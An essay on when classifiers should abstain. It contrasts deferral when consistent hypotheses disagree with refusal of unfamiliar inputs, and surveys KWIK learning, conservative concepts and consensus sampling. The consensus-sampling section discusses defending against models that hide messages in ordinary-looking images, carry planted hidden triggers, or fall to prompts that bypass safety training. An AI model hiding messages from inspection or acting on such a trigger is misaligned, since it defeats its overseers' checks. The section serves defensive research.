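# When a learner should hold back: disagreement among hypotheses versus unfamiliar inputs

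## Two rules for deciding when to hold back

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories, such as tissue scans into healthy and diseased. It ordinarily gives an answer for every input, even when its training provides little basis for one. Its designers can let it withhold the answer and pass the case to a person. Reviewing these cases takes people's time, so the classifier needs a rule for choosing them. Work on such rules goes back at least to C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970.

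Many different ways of sorting inputs usually fit the same training examples. A learner using *ambiguity-based deferral* answers when all these ways of sorting give the same answer for a new input, and asks when they don't. A learner using *novelty-based abstention* answers only when the new input resembles the training examples, and refuses otherwise.

The two rules have the same effect on many inputs. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk that a Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) researcher gave to a general audience at EA Global 2016, describes a classifier that is trained only on images of house cats and dogs and then shown a wild cat. Novelty-based abstention refuses to classify a lion because it looks unlike anything in the training set. Ambiguity-based deferral asks about the lion because "house cats" and "all cats" fit the training images equally well but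 classify the lion differently. The rules give different results when the hypotheses agree on an unfamiliar input or disagree on a familiar one.

### The tank parable and two research problems

People usually illustrate the danger with a story about tanks. In the version Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues told in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2016), the US Army built a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. It did so well on so little data that the researchers grew suspicious. They found that all the pictures of Soviet tanks came from a sunny day and all the pictures of American tanks from a cloudy one, and that the network was sorting them by brightness.

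This probably never happened. Taylor and colleagues credit the story to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, but that article introduces it as a "legend", and its version has no Soviet tanks. The network there has to tell woods with half-hidden tanks from woods without. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects decades of retellings that disagree about the decade, the camera, the terrain and the clue the network used, and finds no primary source for any of them. The essay tentatively traces the story to a question Edward Fredkin recalled asking at a talk in Los Angeles around the early 1960s. He suggested that the speaker's tank-finding network had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have shown that he was right. Taylor and colleagues also report a similar case from Tom Dietterich's laboratory, which he described to them. A classifier sorted microscope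 slides of bugs with remarkable accuracy because the team had made the slides for different bugs on different days, and the size of the bubbles in the slides changed from day to day.

Whatever its history, the parable shows how training data can fail to distinguish between two hypotheses. "Tank type" and "brightness" fit the training pictures equally well but give opposite answers about an American tank in sunshine. Taylor and colleagues want a classifier that can detect that its data lacks this combination and ask about it. A familiarity test may or may not detect the gap, depending on how it measures resemblance, because sunny pictures and American tanks are both familiar and only the pairing is new.

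Two of the eight open problems in the same agenda correspond to the two rules. *Inductive ambiguity identification* is the problem of training a system to detect and report cases whose classification the training data leave badly under-determined. *Conservative concepts* is the problem of training a classifier to form useful concepts that "exclude highly atypical examples and edge cases". Taylor and colleagues explain the second problem with screwdrivers. Show a system 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects, then tell it to make screwdrivers. Under the simplest concept that fits the data, an extremely tiny screwdriver may count, and tiny ones are cheap to make. Under the narrowest concept only the 10,000 scanned objects count, and the system cannot make a new one at all. The useful concept lies somewhere between, and Taylor and colleagues concede that they have no clear account of where.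 (Arbital's *Conservative concept boundary*, an entry in a wiki on AI alignment, poses the same problem with burritos.)

A conservative concept differs slightly from novelty-based abstention because it classifies an unfamiliar object as a "no" instead of giving no answer. This doesn't matter for a machine that acts only on a "yes", but it matters for a classifier whose "no" means "no tumour", because an unfamiliar case would be reported as tumour-free.

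Taylor and colleagues also suggest that a solution to the ambiguity problem might supply the conservative concept, as the set of instances that are "unambiguously positive". Conversely, Arbital's *Identifying ambiguous inductions* lists conservatism, in the sense of a narrower boundary around the training data, among the possible ways to find ambiguities. Neither suggestion comes with a construction. If both worked in general, there would be little reason to prefer one rule over the other. Testing that requires some definitions.

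### Definitions

A *hypothesis* is a candidate rule that maps every possible input to an answer, such as "it is a Soviet tank if the picture is bright." A learner considers some set of hypotheses, such as all straight-line boundaries or all the functions that a given network can compute. A hypothesis is *data-consistent* if it gives the right answer on every training example or, where the labels contain errors, if it fits nearly as well as the best hypothesis in the set. The data-consistent hypotheses in the set make up the *version space*, and the *disagreement region* is the set of inputs on which at least two of them give different answers. With error-free labels, new examples can shrink this region but never enlarge it, because they can only rule hypotheses out.

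A *selective classifier*, as El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define it, is a pair (f, g). The first part, f, is an ordinary classifier. The second, g, is a selection function: where g(x) = 1 the pair returns f(x), and where g(x) = 0 it abstains. (Their general version lets g take values in between, as a probability of answering.) Two numbers describe its performance:

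- *Coverage* is the share of inputs that it answers, which is the average of g(x) over the inputs that arrive.
- The *error among answered inputs*, or selective risk, is the share of those answers that are wrong.

If a selective classifier receives 1,000 inputs, answers 800 and gets 40 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its error rate on answered inputs is 5%. Both figures are needed to judge a classifier, because one that refuses every input makes no mistakes but is useless.

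This general set-up is called selective classification. It does not specify g, so either rule fits. For ambiguity-based deferral, g is 0 on the disagreement region and 1 everywhere else, and f can be any member of the version space, since all members agree wherever the classifier answers. (KWIK learning, for "knows what it knows", applies this rule to a stream of inputs.) For novelty-based abstention, g is 1 wherever x is close enough to the training inputs by some chosen measure.

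The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) notes that a novelty test can run as a separate filter in front of any classifier, because it needs only the new input and the training data, while an ambiguity test needs information from the classifier itself. The survey's "ambiguity rejection" has a wider meaning than ambiguity-based deferral, though. It covers cases where categories overlap, so that inputs with the same features can have different labels, and cases where the true rule lies outside the learner's set of hypotheses. More data of the same kind solves neither problem, but the right label removes disagreement within a version space, because that disagreement comes from missing labels.

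### Confidence is a third signal

Deployed selective classifiers often follow neither rule. A typical neural network gives each category a score and rescales the scores to sum to one. The largest rescaled score serves as the network's confidence, and the classifier answers only when that score exceeds a threshold the designer sets.

Confidence of this kind comes from a single hypothesis, so it does not measure disagreement among hypotheses. A network that sorts tanks by brightness would give a very high score to an American tank in full sun, and the score would not reflect the rival hypothesis that fits the data just as well. El-Yaniv and Wiener look for the selection function with the most coverage at zero error, and they note that thresholding scores, "the commonly used heuristic", does not produce it.

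Confidence doesn't measure familiarity either. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) showed in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that a very common type of network almost always produces high confidence far from its training data. Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces, so the gap between the category scores usually keeps growing along a straight line leading away from the data. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that familiar inputs can get low confidence and unfamiliar ones high confidence. An ordinary input can be a close call between two known categories, and a cat-dog classifier can be confident about an aeroplane that happens to have the features it uses to tell cats from dogs.

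Khosravani (2026), in *Selective Prediction from Agreement*, instead builds a selective classifier that answers only where every hypothesis in an explicitly defined version space gives the same label. Khosravani tested it on a pool of 10,000 small photographs in ten categories, using features from a network already trained on separate images. With 50 labels, the classifier answered 80% of the pool when a coverage-seeking method chose which images to label, but only 14% when another method chose them. Confidence thresholds reached higher coverage in several settings. Khosravani guarantees that the hypotheses agree, but needs further assumptions to guarantee that they are right.

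Two rules can have the same coverage and nearly the same error but refuse different inputs. *CHASE* (Jhawar, Geng and colleagues, 2026) used simulated videos of pairs of lipid bubbles, where the task is to say whether a hidden neck still joins the pair. The researchers trained one predictor of the next video frame for "connected" and another for "disconnected", and abstained when neither predicted clearly better. The predictors represent two rival explanations of each video, not a whole version space. At 80% coverage, the error was 3.80%, against 3.82% for a standard ensemble of networks. But the share of refusals that fell on videos with truly insufficient evidence was about four percentage points higher than the ensemble's. The gap is modest and comes from a simulator, but it means the two rules have to be compared input by input.

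### Four numbers and an interval

For example, the concept might be an unknown interval on the number line, where numbers inside the interval are positive and numbers outside it are negative. The learner has three labeled examples: 3 and 7 are positive, and 10 is negative. An interval fits these data if it starts at or below 3 and ends at or above 7 but below 10.

A learner can test whether a new number is in dispute by adding it to the data first as a positive example and then as a negative one. If some interval fits the data in each case, the number is in dispute. El-Yaniv and Wiener test points the same way for linear classifiers.

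The learner can answer yes for 5, because any interval that contains 3 and 7 also contains 5. It can answer no for 50, because an interval that contained both 3 and 50 would also contain 10, which is a negative example. The consistent intervals disagree about 8.5, since the interval from 3 to 7 excludes it and the interval from 3 to 9 includes it. They also disagree about −40, because the data include no negative example to the left of 3, so the interval may begin at 0 or at −100.

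A familiarity rule could accept any input within 2 of the range of the training examples, or between 1 and 12. This rule would answer 5 and 8.5 and refuse 50 and −40.

| | Consistent intervals agree | Consistent intervals disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar** (between 1 and 12) | **5**: both rules answer | **8.5**: the familiarity rule answers, ambiguity-based deferral asks |
| **Unfamiliar** (outside 1 to 12) | **50**: ambiguity-based deferral answers no, the familiarity rule refuses | **−40**: both rules hold back |

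A confidence threshold sorts the same numbers in yet another way. Suppose the learner settles on one interval, with its right edge at 8.5, halfway between 7 and 10, and its left edge at 1.5, equally far beyond 3. Its confidence in each answer is the distance from the input to the nearest edge. That confidence is zero at 8.5 and 41.5 at both 50 and −40, although the data determine the label of 50 and leave the label of −40 entirely open. The learner answers 5, 50 and −40, and refuses only 8.5.

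Taylor and colleagues' candidate for a conservative concept is the set of unambiguous positives, which here runs from 3 to 7. This is a reasonable narrow concept, but it differs from the familiar range, which runs from 1 to 12 and includes numbers that are certainly negative examples.

Which rule answers more depends on the inputs. If they are spread evenly between 1 and 12, the familiarity rule answers all of them and ambiguity-based deferral answers 55% (3 to 7 and 10 to 12). If they are spread evenly between −50 and 50, the familiarity rule answers 11% and ambiguity-based deferral 44%. If the true interval runs from 0 to 8, the familiarity rule, which answers from the fitted interval of 1.5 to 8.5, is wrong on about 9% of the inputs it answers in either case, and ambiguity-based deferral is never wrong. Asking a person for a label also affects the two rules differently. If the person labels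 0 as negative, ambiguity-based deferral can then answer −40 as well, since no interval can contain −40 and 3 without containing 0. The familiarity rule still defers on −40, because the nearest example is 40 away.

Ambiguity-based deferral makes no mistakes here because we assume *realizability*, meaning that the correct hypothesis is among those the learner considers. The two rules disagree in two cells, and the assumption matters most in the one containing 50. Suppose the true concept also included every number above 40. No single interval would describe it, the unanimous "no" at 50 would be wrong, and the familiarity rule would have been right to refuse. At 8.5, the familiarity rule answers because labelled examples are close, but the two nearest, 7 and 10, are equally close and have opposite labels, so anyone defending the rule has to explain why closeness is a reason to answer.

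## The case for deferring when hypotheses disagree

Given realizability, ambiguity-based deferral makes no mistakes with hypotheses of any kind, not just intervals. The proof takes two lines:

1. The correct hypothesis gives the right answer on every training example, so if the learner considers it at all, it belongs to the version space.
2. If every member of the version space gives the same answer for a new input, the correct hypothesis gives that answer too, so the answer is right.

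This proof holds wherever the new input comes from. It could be a typical case, a case from another country or decade, or one that an opponent picked to cause a mistake. The training inputs don't have to be representative either, as long as their labels are correct. Most guarantees in learning theory, by contrast, only limit the average error on inputs from the same distribution as the training data.

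Khani, Rinard and Liang (2016), in *Unanimous Prediction for 100% Precision with Application to Learning Semantic Mappings*, call answering only when hypotheses agree the *unanimity principle*. Their motivating example is a user who asks a system how many painkillers to take. A wrong number could be harmful, and users' questions may not resemble those in the training data. They want a system that either says "don't know" or is certain to be right.

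El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no learner with a guarantee of zero error can answer more inputs than this rule does. If a learner answered an input on which two data-consistent hypotheses differ, its answer would contradict at least one of them, and the training data could not rule that hypothesis out.

The proof does not establish how many inputs the learner will answer. Most of the research is on that question and on ways to check for agreement without listing every hypothesis.

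### Reliable learning

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, gave the idea an early formal definition. They built on Leslie Valiant's definition of learning, which requires a learner to find, with high probability, a rule that is right on nearly all inputs. Such a rule can still be wrong on rare inputs. For example, a program that learns which people count as a taxpayer's dependents might encounter an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose intervening relatives have all died. Valiant's definition allows a mistake here because such cases are so rare, but Rivest and Sloan wanted the program to answer "I don't know".

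A learner is *reliable* if the program it produces answers "yes" only on positive instances and "no" only on negative ones. A program that always answers "I don't know" meets this condition, so the learner must also be *useful*: with high probability, its program answers "I don't know" on only a small share of inputs. Reliability covers every possible input, but usefulness is measured over the training distribution. If the input distribution changes, the program's "yes" and "no" answers stay correct, but it may answer "I don't know" to every input.

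Rivest and Sloan's method needs a teacher who splits a complicated concept into simple parts and teaches one per lesson. Each part is an "and" or an "or" of two earlier items, so the learner can list every candidate formula and keep all those that fit the examples. In later lessons, the learner uses an example only if the remaining formulas for each earlier part agree on it. When the finished program outputs "I don't know", the learner can identify the part responsible and ask the teacher for more examples of it.

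Around 1990 Jyrki Kivinen showed that this kind of learning can require an exponential number of examples even for very simple concepts, such as boxes with sides parallel to the axes. Intervals, which are one-dimensional boxes, show part of the difficulty. If the true interval is so short that no training example falls inside it, every example is negative. For any new number, a tiny interval that contains it then fits the data, and so does one that excludes it, so the learner cannot answer for any number it has not seen. An ordinary learner that always answered "no" would almost always be right.

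### Knowing what it knows

Rivest and Sloan's usefulness requirement assumes that inputs keep coming from one distribution. A learner that acts in the world can break this assumption by itself, because its actions affect what it sees next. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, designed the KWIK framework for such learners. A run goes as follows:

1. The learner knows the set of hypotheses. The environment picks one of them as the truth, and may pick the most awkward one.
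2. At each step the environment picks an input, again as awkwardly as it likes.
3. The learner gives an answer or says "I don't know".
4. If it says "I don't know", it sees the correct output, sometimes with noise.

A single inaccurate answer makes the run a failure, and the learner must keep the probability of failure below a set limit. It must also keep the total number of "I don't know" replies below a fixed bound, however long the run lasts.

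For a finite set of hypotheses and noise-free outputs, a simple *enumeration algorithm* meets both requirements. It keeps the version space as a list and answers only when every hypothesis on the list gives the same output. Otherwise it returns "I don't know", receives the correct output and removes every hypothesis that gave a different one. Because the hypotheses disagreed, this removes at least one of them each time, but never the true one. A learner that starts with N hypotheses can therefore return "I don't know" at most N − 1 times, after which only the true hypothesis remains.

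Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar. One regular patron, the instigator, starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who is who. With ten patrons there are 90 possible pairs, so the owner says "I don't know" on at most 89 nights. Memorising the result for each possible group of patrons could take 1,024 such nights. In practice 89 is pessimistic, because one night can rule out many pairs. If a fight breaks out among three patrons, the instigator is one of the three and the peacemaker is one of the other seven, which leaves 21 pairs. If all ten patrons turn up on the first night, the owner can predict that there will be no fight without ever having seen a full bar, because the peacemaker is present under all 90 hypotheses.

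Some infinite sets also have small bounds, including linear functions and distances from an unknown point on a plane. For distances, three "I don't know" replies are enough. After each reply, the learner is told the distance from one place to the unknown point, which puts the point on a circle, and two circles usually leave two candidates. The learner can then already answer for any place on the line through the circles' centres, however far along it, because each is equally far from both candidates.

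With other sets of hypotheses, the learner may have to defer very often. Suppose the truth is an "and" of some of n yes/no attributes. A learner that may make mistakes can guess "false" whenever it is unsure, and it will make at most n + 1 mistakes. A KWIK learner may have to say "I don't know" on the order of 2^(n/2) times, which is about a million for 40 attributes. If a person has to supply the answer each time, a few dozen mistakes may be preferable unless a single mistake would be disastrous.

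### How much a trained classifier can answer

A KWIK learner gets the correct output each time it asks. Many classifiers instead learn once, from a fixed training set, and then have to answer or refuse. El-Yaniv and Wiener's name for ambiguity-based deferral in this setting is the *consistent selective strategy*. Its error is zero by the two-line proof, so what remains is its coverage. If the training examples are a random sample and the hypotheses are finite in number, then with probability at least 1 − δ

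coverage ≥ 1 − [(ln 2) · min(|F|, |X|) + ln(1/δ)] / m,

where |F| is the number of hypotheses, |X| the number of possible inputs and m the number of training examples.

The proof starts with any group of hypotheses that disagree among themselves on at least a share ε of the inputs. Any training example from that share eliminates at least one member, so the whole group survives m examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^m. There are at most 2^|F| such groups, so the chance that any of them survives whole is at most 2^|F| · (1 − ε)^m, which is at most 2^|F| · e^(−εm). Setting this last bound equal to δ gives the formula.

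With 100 hypotheses, 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, the strategy answers at least 92.8% of inputs. With a million hypotheses, the formula gives no guarantee until there are about 700,000 examples. An ordinary learner, which always answers, needs far fewer because its guarantee depends on the logarithm of the number of hypotheses. With the same million hypotheses, a thousand examples are enough to keep its error below 1.7%. El-Yaniv and Wiener also construct cases that nearly match their bound, so a better proof would not remove the gap.

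When the set of hypotheses is infinite, coverage can fall to zero. In El-Yaniv and Wiener's example, the hypotheses are straight lines on a plane, and all the inputs lie on two arcs that bulge towards each other, like back-to-back brackets. The true boundary runs between the arcs. Because each arc is curved, a line can cut off a sliver containing any new point and still classify every training point correctly. The consistent lines therefore disagree about almost every new point, and coverage is zero however many examples the learner has. Yet the new points come from the same arcs as the training points, and a vertical line down the middle would classify them all correctly. A defender of the rule has to accept that it sometimes refuses ordinary inputs.

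This depends on an unlucky arrangement of inputs. When the inputs come from a finite mixture of bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions, El-Yaniv and Wiener show that coverage for linear boundaries approaches 100% as the number of examples grows.

### Noisy labels

Mislabelled examples can eliminate the correct hypothesis, and then the first line of the two-line proof no longer holds. *Agnostic Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2011) deals with this by keeping more hypotheses. Its strategy finds the hypothesis with the fewest errors on the training data, keeps every other hypothesis whose training error rate is within a certain margin of that one's, and answers only where all of them agree. The margin is wide enough that the best hypothesis in the set is very likely to be kept. If it is kept, every answer the classifier gives matches that hypothesis's answer, including where that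 hypothesis is wrong.

The margin in the theorem is very wide. For straight lines on a plane, with 1,000 examples and δ = 5%, it is about 94 percentage points. If the best line misclassifies 4% of the training examples, the same line with its two labels swapped misclassifies 96%, and that 92-point gap is within the margin. The two hypotheses disagree on every input, so the classifier would defer on every input. With 100,000 examples, the margin is still about 12 points.

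For practical use, El-Yaniv and Wiener turn the idea into a score called the *disbelief index*. They fit a classifier as usual, then fit it again while forcing it to give the new input the opposite label. If the forced classifier makes many more training errors, the data strongly support the original label. If it makes hardly any more, a hypothesis that gives the opposite label fits the data about as well, so the input is a good one to refuse.

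Tests on six medical datasets compared the disbelief index with the usual score, distance from the decision boundary, using 100 training cases at a time and averaging over 500 random splits. The disbelief index did better on five datasets and about equally well on the sixth, hepatitis. On the Pima diabetes data, the usual method's error never fell below 8%, however many cases it refused, while the error under the disbelief index fell steadily to zero as refusals increased. The disbelief index takes much longer to run because it refits classifiers for every new case. The training and test cases came from the same datasets, so the results support the index as a measure of doubt on ordinary inputs but don't show how it performs on unfamiliar ones.

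### Combining familiar parts into new questions

Khani and colleagues applied the exact rule to *semantic parsing*, the task of translating an English question into a database query. Their hypotheses are mappings that assign each word a collection of query terms, and the query for a sentence is the sum of its words' terms. If the training data contain queries for "cities in Iowa", "cities in Ohio" and "area of Iowa", the system can compute the query for "area of Ohio" by subtracting the query for "cities in Iowa" from the one for "cities in Ohio" and adding the one for "area of Iowa". It can do this without determining which word produces which term, because every mapping that fits the three examples gives the same query for "area of Ohio".

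The system only has to check two of the infinitely many mappings. Khani and colleagues let the mappings contain fractions, so the consistent ones form a solid shape without holes or dents. They take one mapping from the interior of this shape and a second at random from a small ball around it. If any two consistent mappings disagree about a sentence, then with probability 1 these two disagree as well.

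The system trained on 600 questions about US geography from the GeoQuery dataset and was tested on the other 280. It made no errors on the questions it answered. It recovered 70% of the query terms and complete queries for 59% of the questions. The best existing parser reached 91.1% on both precision and recall, but it offered no guarantee and used more hand-designed features.

Khani and colleagues concede that their assumptions are incorrect for real language, so the true mapping was probably not in the set. The perfect score is encouraging for that reason, but it comes from only about 165 complete queries. A system with a true error rate of nearly 2% would have a reasonable chance of matching it.

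### Asking a demonstrator

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, use disagreement among hypotheses to decide when a learner that imitates a person should hand control back. Most theory about imitation assumes the learner can restart after a mistake, like a driving program that gets a new car after every crash. Cohen and colleagues assume the learner can never restart and its situation may drift anywhere, so a guarantee tied to the training distribution would be of little use.

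The learner starts with a list of possible models of the demonstrator and a prior weight for each, and updates the weights every time the demonstrator acts. It then ranks the models by weight and selects each one whose weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it. The learner takes each available action with the lowest probability that any selected model assigns to it, and asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability. If two models are selected, and one gives 70% to turning left and 30% to turning right while the other gives 50% to each, the learner turns left with probability 50%, turns right with probability 30% and asks with probability 20%.

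Cohen and colleagues prove that the chance that the learner asks falls towards zero over time, and that the true model is very likely to stay among the leading ones if α is small enough. They also prove that an event the demonstrator would almost never cause remains unlikely when the learner acts instead. Their limit on the probability of such an event shrinks only slowly as the event gets rarer under the demonstrator, but it applies however bad the event is.

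Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three fussy clients. The learner has about half a million models of her, and a client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching the mix that client wants. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked her an average of 487 times per run, about 4% of the recommendations, and no client ever quit. The theoretical limit is far looser. If all the models start with equal weight, it caps the sum of the cubed asking probabilities at about 10^50 for this example. Cohen and colleagues call the limit's steep dependence on the true model's prior weight a weakness of their approach.

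### Consensus among generative models

Models that write text or draw pictures choose each output at random from a vast range of possibilities, so two sound models seldom produce the same one. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, therefore look for agreement about probabilities. Their algorithm takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which:

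1. Pick one of the models at random and have it produce an output.
2. Work out the probability with which each of the k models would have produced that output.
3. Divide the average of the s lowest probabilities by the average of all k. Return the output with a probability equal to this ratio.
4. Otherwise start again, and abstain after R unsuccessful rounds.

Suppose two of three models are safe. If the models assign probabilities of 2%, 3% and 4% to an output, the algorithm returns it with probability 2.5/3, or 83%. If one model assigns it 90% and the others assign it 0.1% each, the algorithm returns it with probability of about 0.3%. An output to which only one model gives a high probability may be brilliant or sabotage. The algorithm cannot distinguish the two, so it nearly always discards the output.

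Kalai and colleagues prove that their algorithm's chance of returning a harmful output is at most R times the average chance among the s safest models. This holds for any definition of "harmful", so nobody has to write one down. They care most about harms that inspection cannot reveal, such as a message hidden in an ordinary-looking picture. In small experiments, the algorithm suppressed such messages as the theory predicts.

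How often the algorithm abstains depends on how much the safe models overlap. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, it abstains at most 12% of the time if allowed 20 rounds. Allowing more rounds reduces abstention but raises the limit on risk in proportion. On long texts, even safe language models may overlap very little, so the algorithm would nearly always abstain. It is better suited to short, tightly specified answers, such as chemical formulas or yes/no decisions. A follow-up, *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025), proposes a variant that tracks acceptance probabilities after failed rounds and identifies models that are unsafe to sample from on a given task.

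Consensus sampling compares a small number k of trained models rather than a whole version space. Instead of realizability, it assumes that s of the k models are safe. This is plausible when an attacker has planted a hidden trigger in one model, because the attacker would have to plant the same trigger in more than k − s models to violate the assumption. It is less plausible for prompts that get around safety training, because the same prompt often works on many models.

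### When the truth is missing from the set

All these guarantees depend on realizability or something like it. Without it, the surviving hypotheses can agree on a wrong answer, as the intervals did about the number 50 when the true concept also included every number above 40. The correct label may even be missing from every hypothesis's possible outputs, as when an animal belongs to a species not among them. Cohen and colleagues write that "realistically, in many contexts, the realizability assumption is infeasible", because no computational model of a person matches the person exactly.

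More experience may not expose the problem. A learner that requests a label only when its hypotheses disagree will never request one for 50, so it will never see the label that would prove them all wrong. The KWIK enumeration algorithm has the same limitation. It can discover that every hypothesis on its list is false, but only from a label it requested because some of them disagreed.

Defenders of the rule can reply that the learner should consider more hypotheses. A larger set is more likely to contain the truth, and enlarging the set adds no errors, because whenever all the hypotheses in the larger version space agree on an input, so do those in the smaller version space inside it. The drawback is lower coverage, since each added hypothesis might disagree with the others.

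When Khani and colleagues let their mappings contain fractions and then negative numbers, the system needed only slightly more examples to answer everything in an artificial test. They also considered allowing for mislabelled examples in the version with fractions, but the rule would not have worked there, because any sufficiently small change to a consistent mapping would have given another consistent mapping, and the mappings would not have agreed about any input.

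The same can happen in the interval example. Suppose the learner also considers pairs of intervals, so that its set includes the concept with the extra region above 40. It now defers on 50, as it should. But it also defers on 5, because a short interval around 3 and another around 7 fit the data and leave 5 out. It can answer only for the three numbers whose labels it has seen. If the truth is a single interval, more examples never help, because the data always allow a gap between two neighbouring positive examples, or a short extra interval between two neighbouring negative ones. The learner would need a further assumption to regain any coverage, such as a minimum length for intervals and gaps, and that assumption could also be false.

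Another response is to weaken the guarantee. Szita and Szepesvári, in *Agnostic KWIK Learning and Efficient Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, allow the KWIK learner's best hypothesis to be somewhat inaccurate, and find that learning can then be substantially slower even on simple problems. Wiener and El-Yaniv (2015), in *Agnostic Pointwise-Competitive Selective Classification*, show that when the truth lies outside the hypothesis set, the answers given by the strategy for noisy labels still match those of the best hypothesis in the set. This guarantee is useful for ordinary inputs, but for unfamiliar ones it loses most of what made the original attractive, because "best" means the fewest errors on inputs from the training distribution. If those inputs all lie between 1 and 12, the best single interval runs from 0 to 8, and a learner that matches it perfectly still wrongly answers "no"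 for 50.

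## The case for refusing inputs unlike the training data

Under the familiarity rule, the learner would have refused to answer for 50, because no training example lay near it. A designer who suspected that the true concept included an extra region above 40 would have added that possibility to the learner's hypotheses. The dangerous omissions are therefore the ones nobody thought of, and the training data can't reveal them because the surviving hypotheses all fit those data.

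Designers know a classifier's error rate on the kinds of inputs they tested, but not on inputs unlike those. Suppose it gets 2% of familiar test cases wrong, and a familiarity test accepts 95% of familiar inputs. Even if every mistake falls on an accepted input, the error rate among accepted familiar inputs is 2/95, or about 2.1%. This figure comes from counting mistakes, so it doesn't depend on realizability.

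*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) gives the example of a model trained on one cycle of a sine wave, from −π to π. The model's predictions follow the curve inside that range and drift away from it outside. Valdenegro-Toro advises against training a detector on examples of unfamiliar inputs unless the designers know which kinds to expect, because the detector will do well on the kinds collected and fail on the endless others. Novelty-based abstention needs only a description of familiar inputs, not examples of unfamiliar ones.

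### Conservative concepts

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, developed the idea of a conservative concept for machines that make things as well as classify them. He wants a concept that is both simple and narrow. In the first example in his Arbital entry, a person says that 3, 5, 13 and 19 are instances of a concept and that 4, 14 and 28 are not. "All odd numbers" is simple and fits these answers, but it also covers −1 and 9^999, which are otherwise quite unlike the examples. "All odd numbers between 3 and 19" fits too and covers only nine numbers. "All prime numbers between 3 and 19" covers seven but is slightly more complicated. The narrowest concept is a list of the four examples, which isn't a simple rule.

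Yudkowsky's burrito example shows why the concept should be narrow. Someone shows a machine five burritos and five other objects, then asks it for a new burrito that is safe to eat. None of the ten objects contains botulinum toxin, so the simplest rule that separates the burritos from the rest has no clause about poison. If the designer adds a burrito containing botulinum as a negative example, the machine might avoid botulinum but allow ricin, and after a ricin example it might still allow radioactive iodine. A narrow concept could exclude all three because none of the five good burritos contained them, so the designer would not have to think of any poisons. In a reply to a reader, Yudkowsky justifies the approach by saying that the training data "may be ambiguous in some way we don't know about".

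In Taylor and colleagues' screwdriver example, the machine can't make anything that fits the narrowest concept, because it can't copy a scanned screwdriver to the precision of the scan and may not have the right shades of paint. A useful concept has to ignore the exact shade of the handle but not a length of two millimetres. Taylor and colleagues suggest having a program find the important features of the examples and requiring resemblance only in those. They warn that such a program may still accept strange cases that match the examples on every feature it uses but are wrong.

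Comparing images isn't enough either, since a poisoned burrito can look exactly like a wholesome one. Yudkowsky therefore wants the machine to draw its boundary around the causes of its sensory data, in this case the burritos themselves, instead of around the images. To do this, the machine needs a model of how objects produce what the camera records.

*Conservative planning* applies the same idea to methods. To make a burrito, a conservative planner buys ingredients and cooks them instead of using nanomachines, because people usually make burritos by cooking. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a machine watches human players run around in a game and then must make a character move a box across a room. The character can fly, but a conservative plan keeps it on the ground, as the human players did. Some programs that learn to act from recorded data work under a similar restriction. Yudkowsky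 presents conservatism as one safeguard among several. In his view, a machine that grants a wish in ordinary ways, with ordinary results, is closer to safe but "hardly" safe.

### A region with a known refusal rate

Yudkowsky doesn't give a procedure for drawing the boundary. Statisticians have studied a related problem, which is to find the smallest region that contains a chosen share of a distribution. For a share of 95%, the region S should

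minimise volume(S), subject to P(x ∈ S) ≥ 0.95,

where x is a random input from the training distribution.

The region has to be the smallest one that contains 95% of the distribution because infinitely many regions contain that much, as Le Lan and Dinh (2020) note in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. For a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, one such region is the interval from −1.96 to 1.96. Another is every number except those between −0.063 and 0.063, which excludes the most typical values but includes the number 1,000,000.

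The *density* of a distribution at a point measures how concentrated probability is around that point. Gao, Shan and colleagues (2025) explain in *Computing High-dimensional Confidence Sets for Arbitrary Distributions* that the smallest region consists of the points whose density is above some threshold. A learner can therefore test for familiarity by estimating the density and refusing inputs where it falls below the threshold.

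Even with a poor estimate of the region, designers can control how often the test refuses familiar inputs. The method belongs to a family called conformal prediction:

1. Choose any score for how strange an input is.
2. Set aside 99 familiar examples that played no part in building the score, and compute the score of each.
3. Use the fifth-highest of these scores as the threshold, and refuse any input that scores above it.

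If a new input is familiar, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. The test refuses it only if it ranks in the top five, so the chance of a false refusal is 5% (or less, if scores tie). This argument requires only that the new input and the 99 examples are *exchangeable*, meaning that they were equally likely to arrive in any order. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution or the quality of the score.

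The guarantee covers only the average refusal rate on familiar inputs. If 4% of a hospital's patients are children, a test with a 5% refusal rate could refuse every child. The guarantee also places no limit on how many unfamiliar inputs the test accepts. A test that ignored the input and refused 5% of cases at random would satisfy it. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) make the same distinction about their detector in *The Signal in the Noise*. They say familiar data are enough to set the rate of false refusals, but a worse model of those data will miss more unfamiliar inputs.

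The classifier can also be wrong about an input that the familiarity rule accepts. In the interval example, the rule accepts 8.5, even though the data don't determine its label. The 2.1% limit is also an average, so the classifier could still be wrong every time on some rare kind of familiar input.

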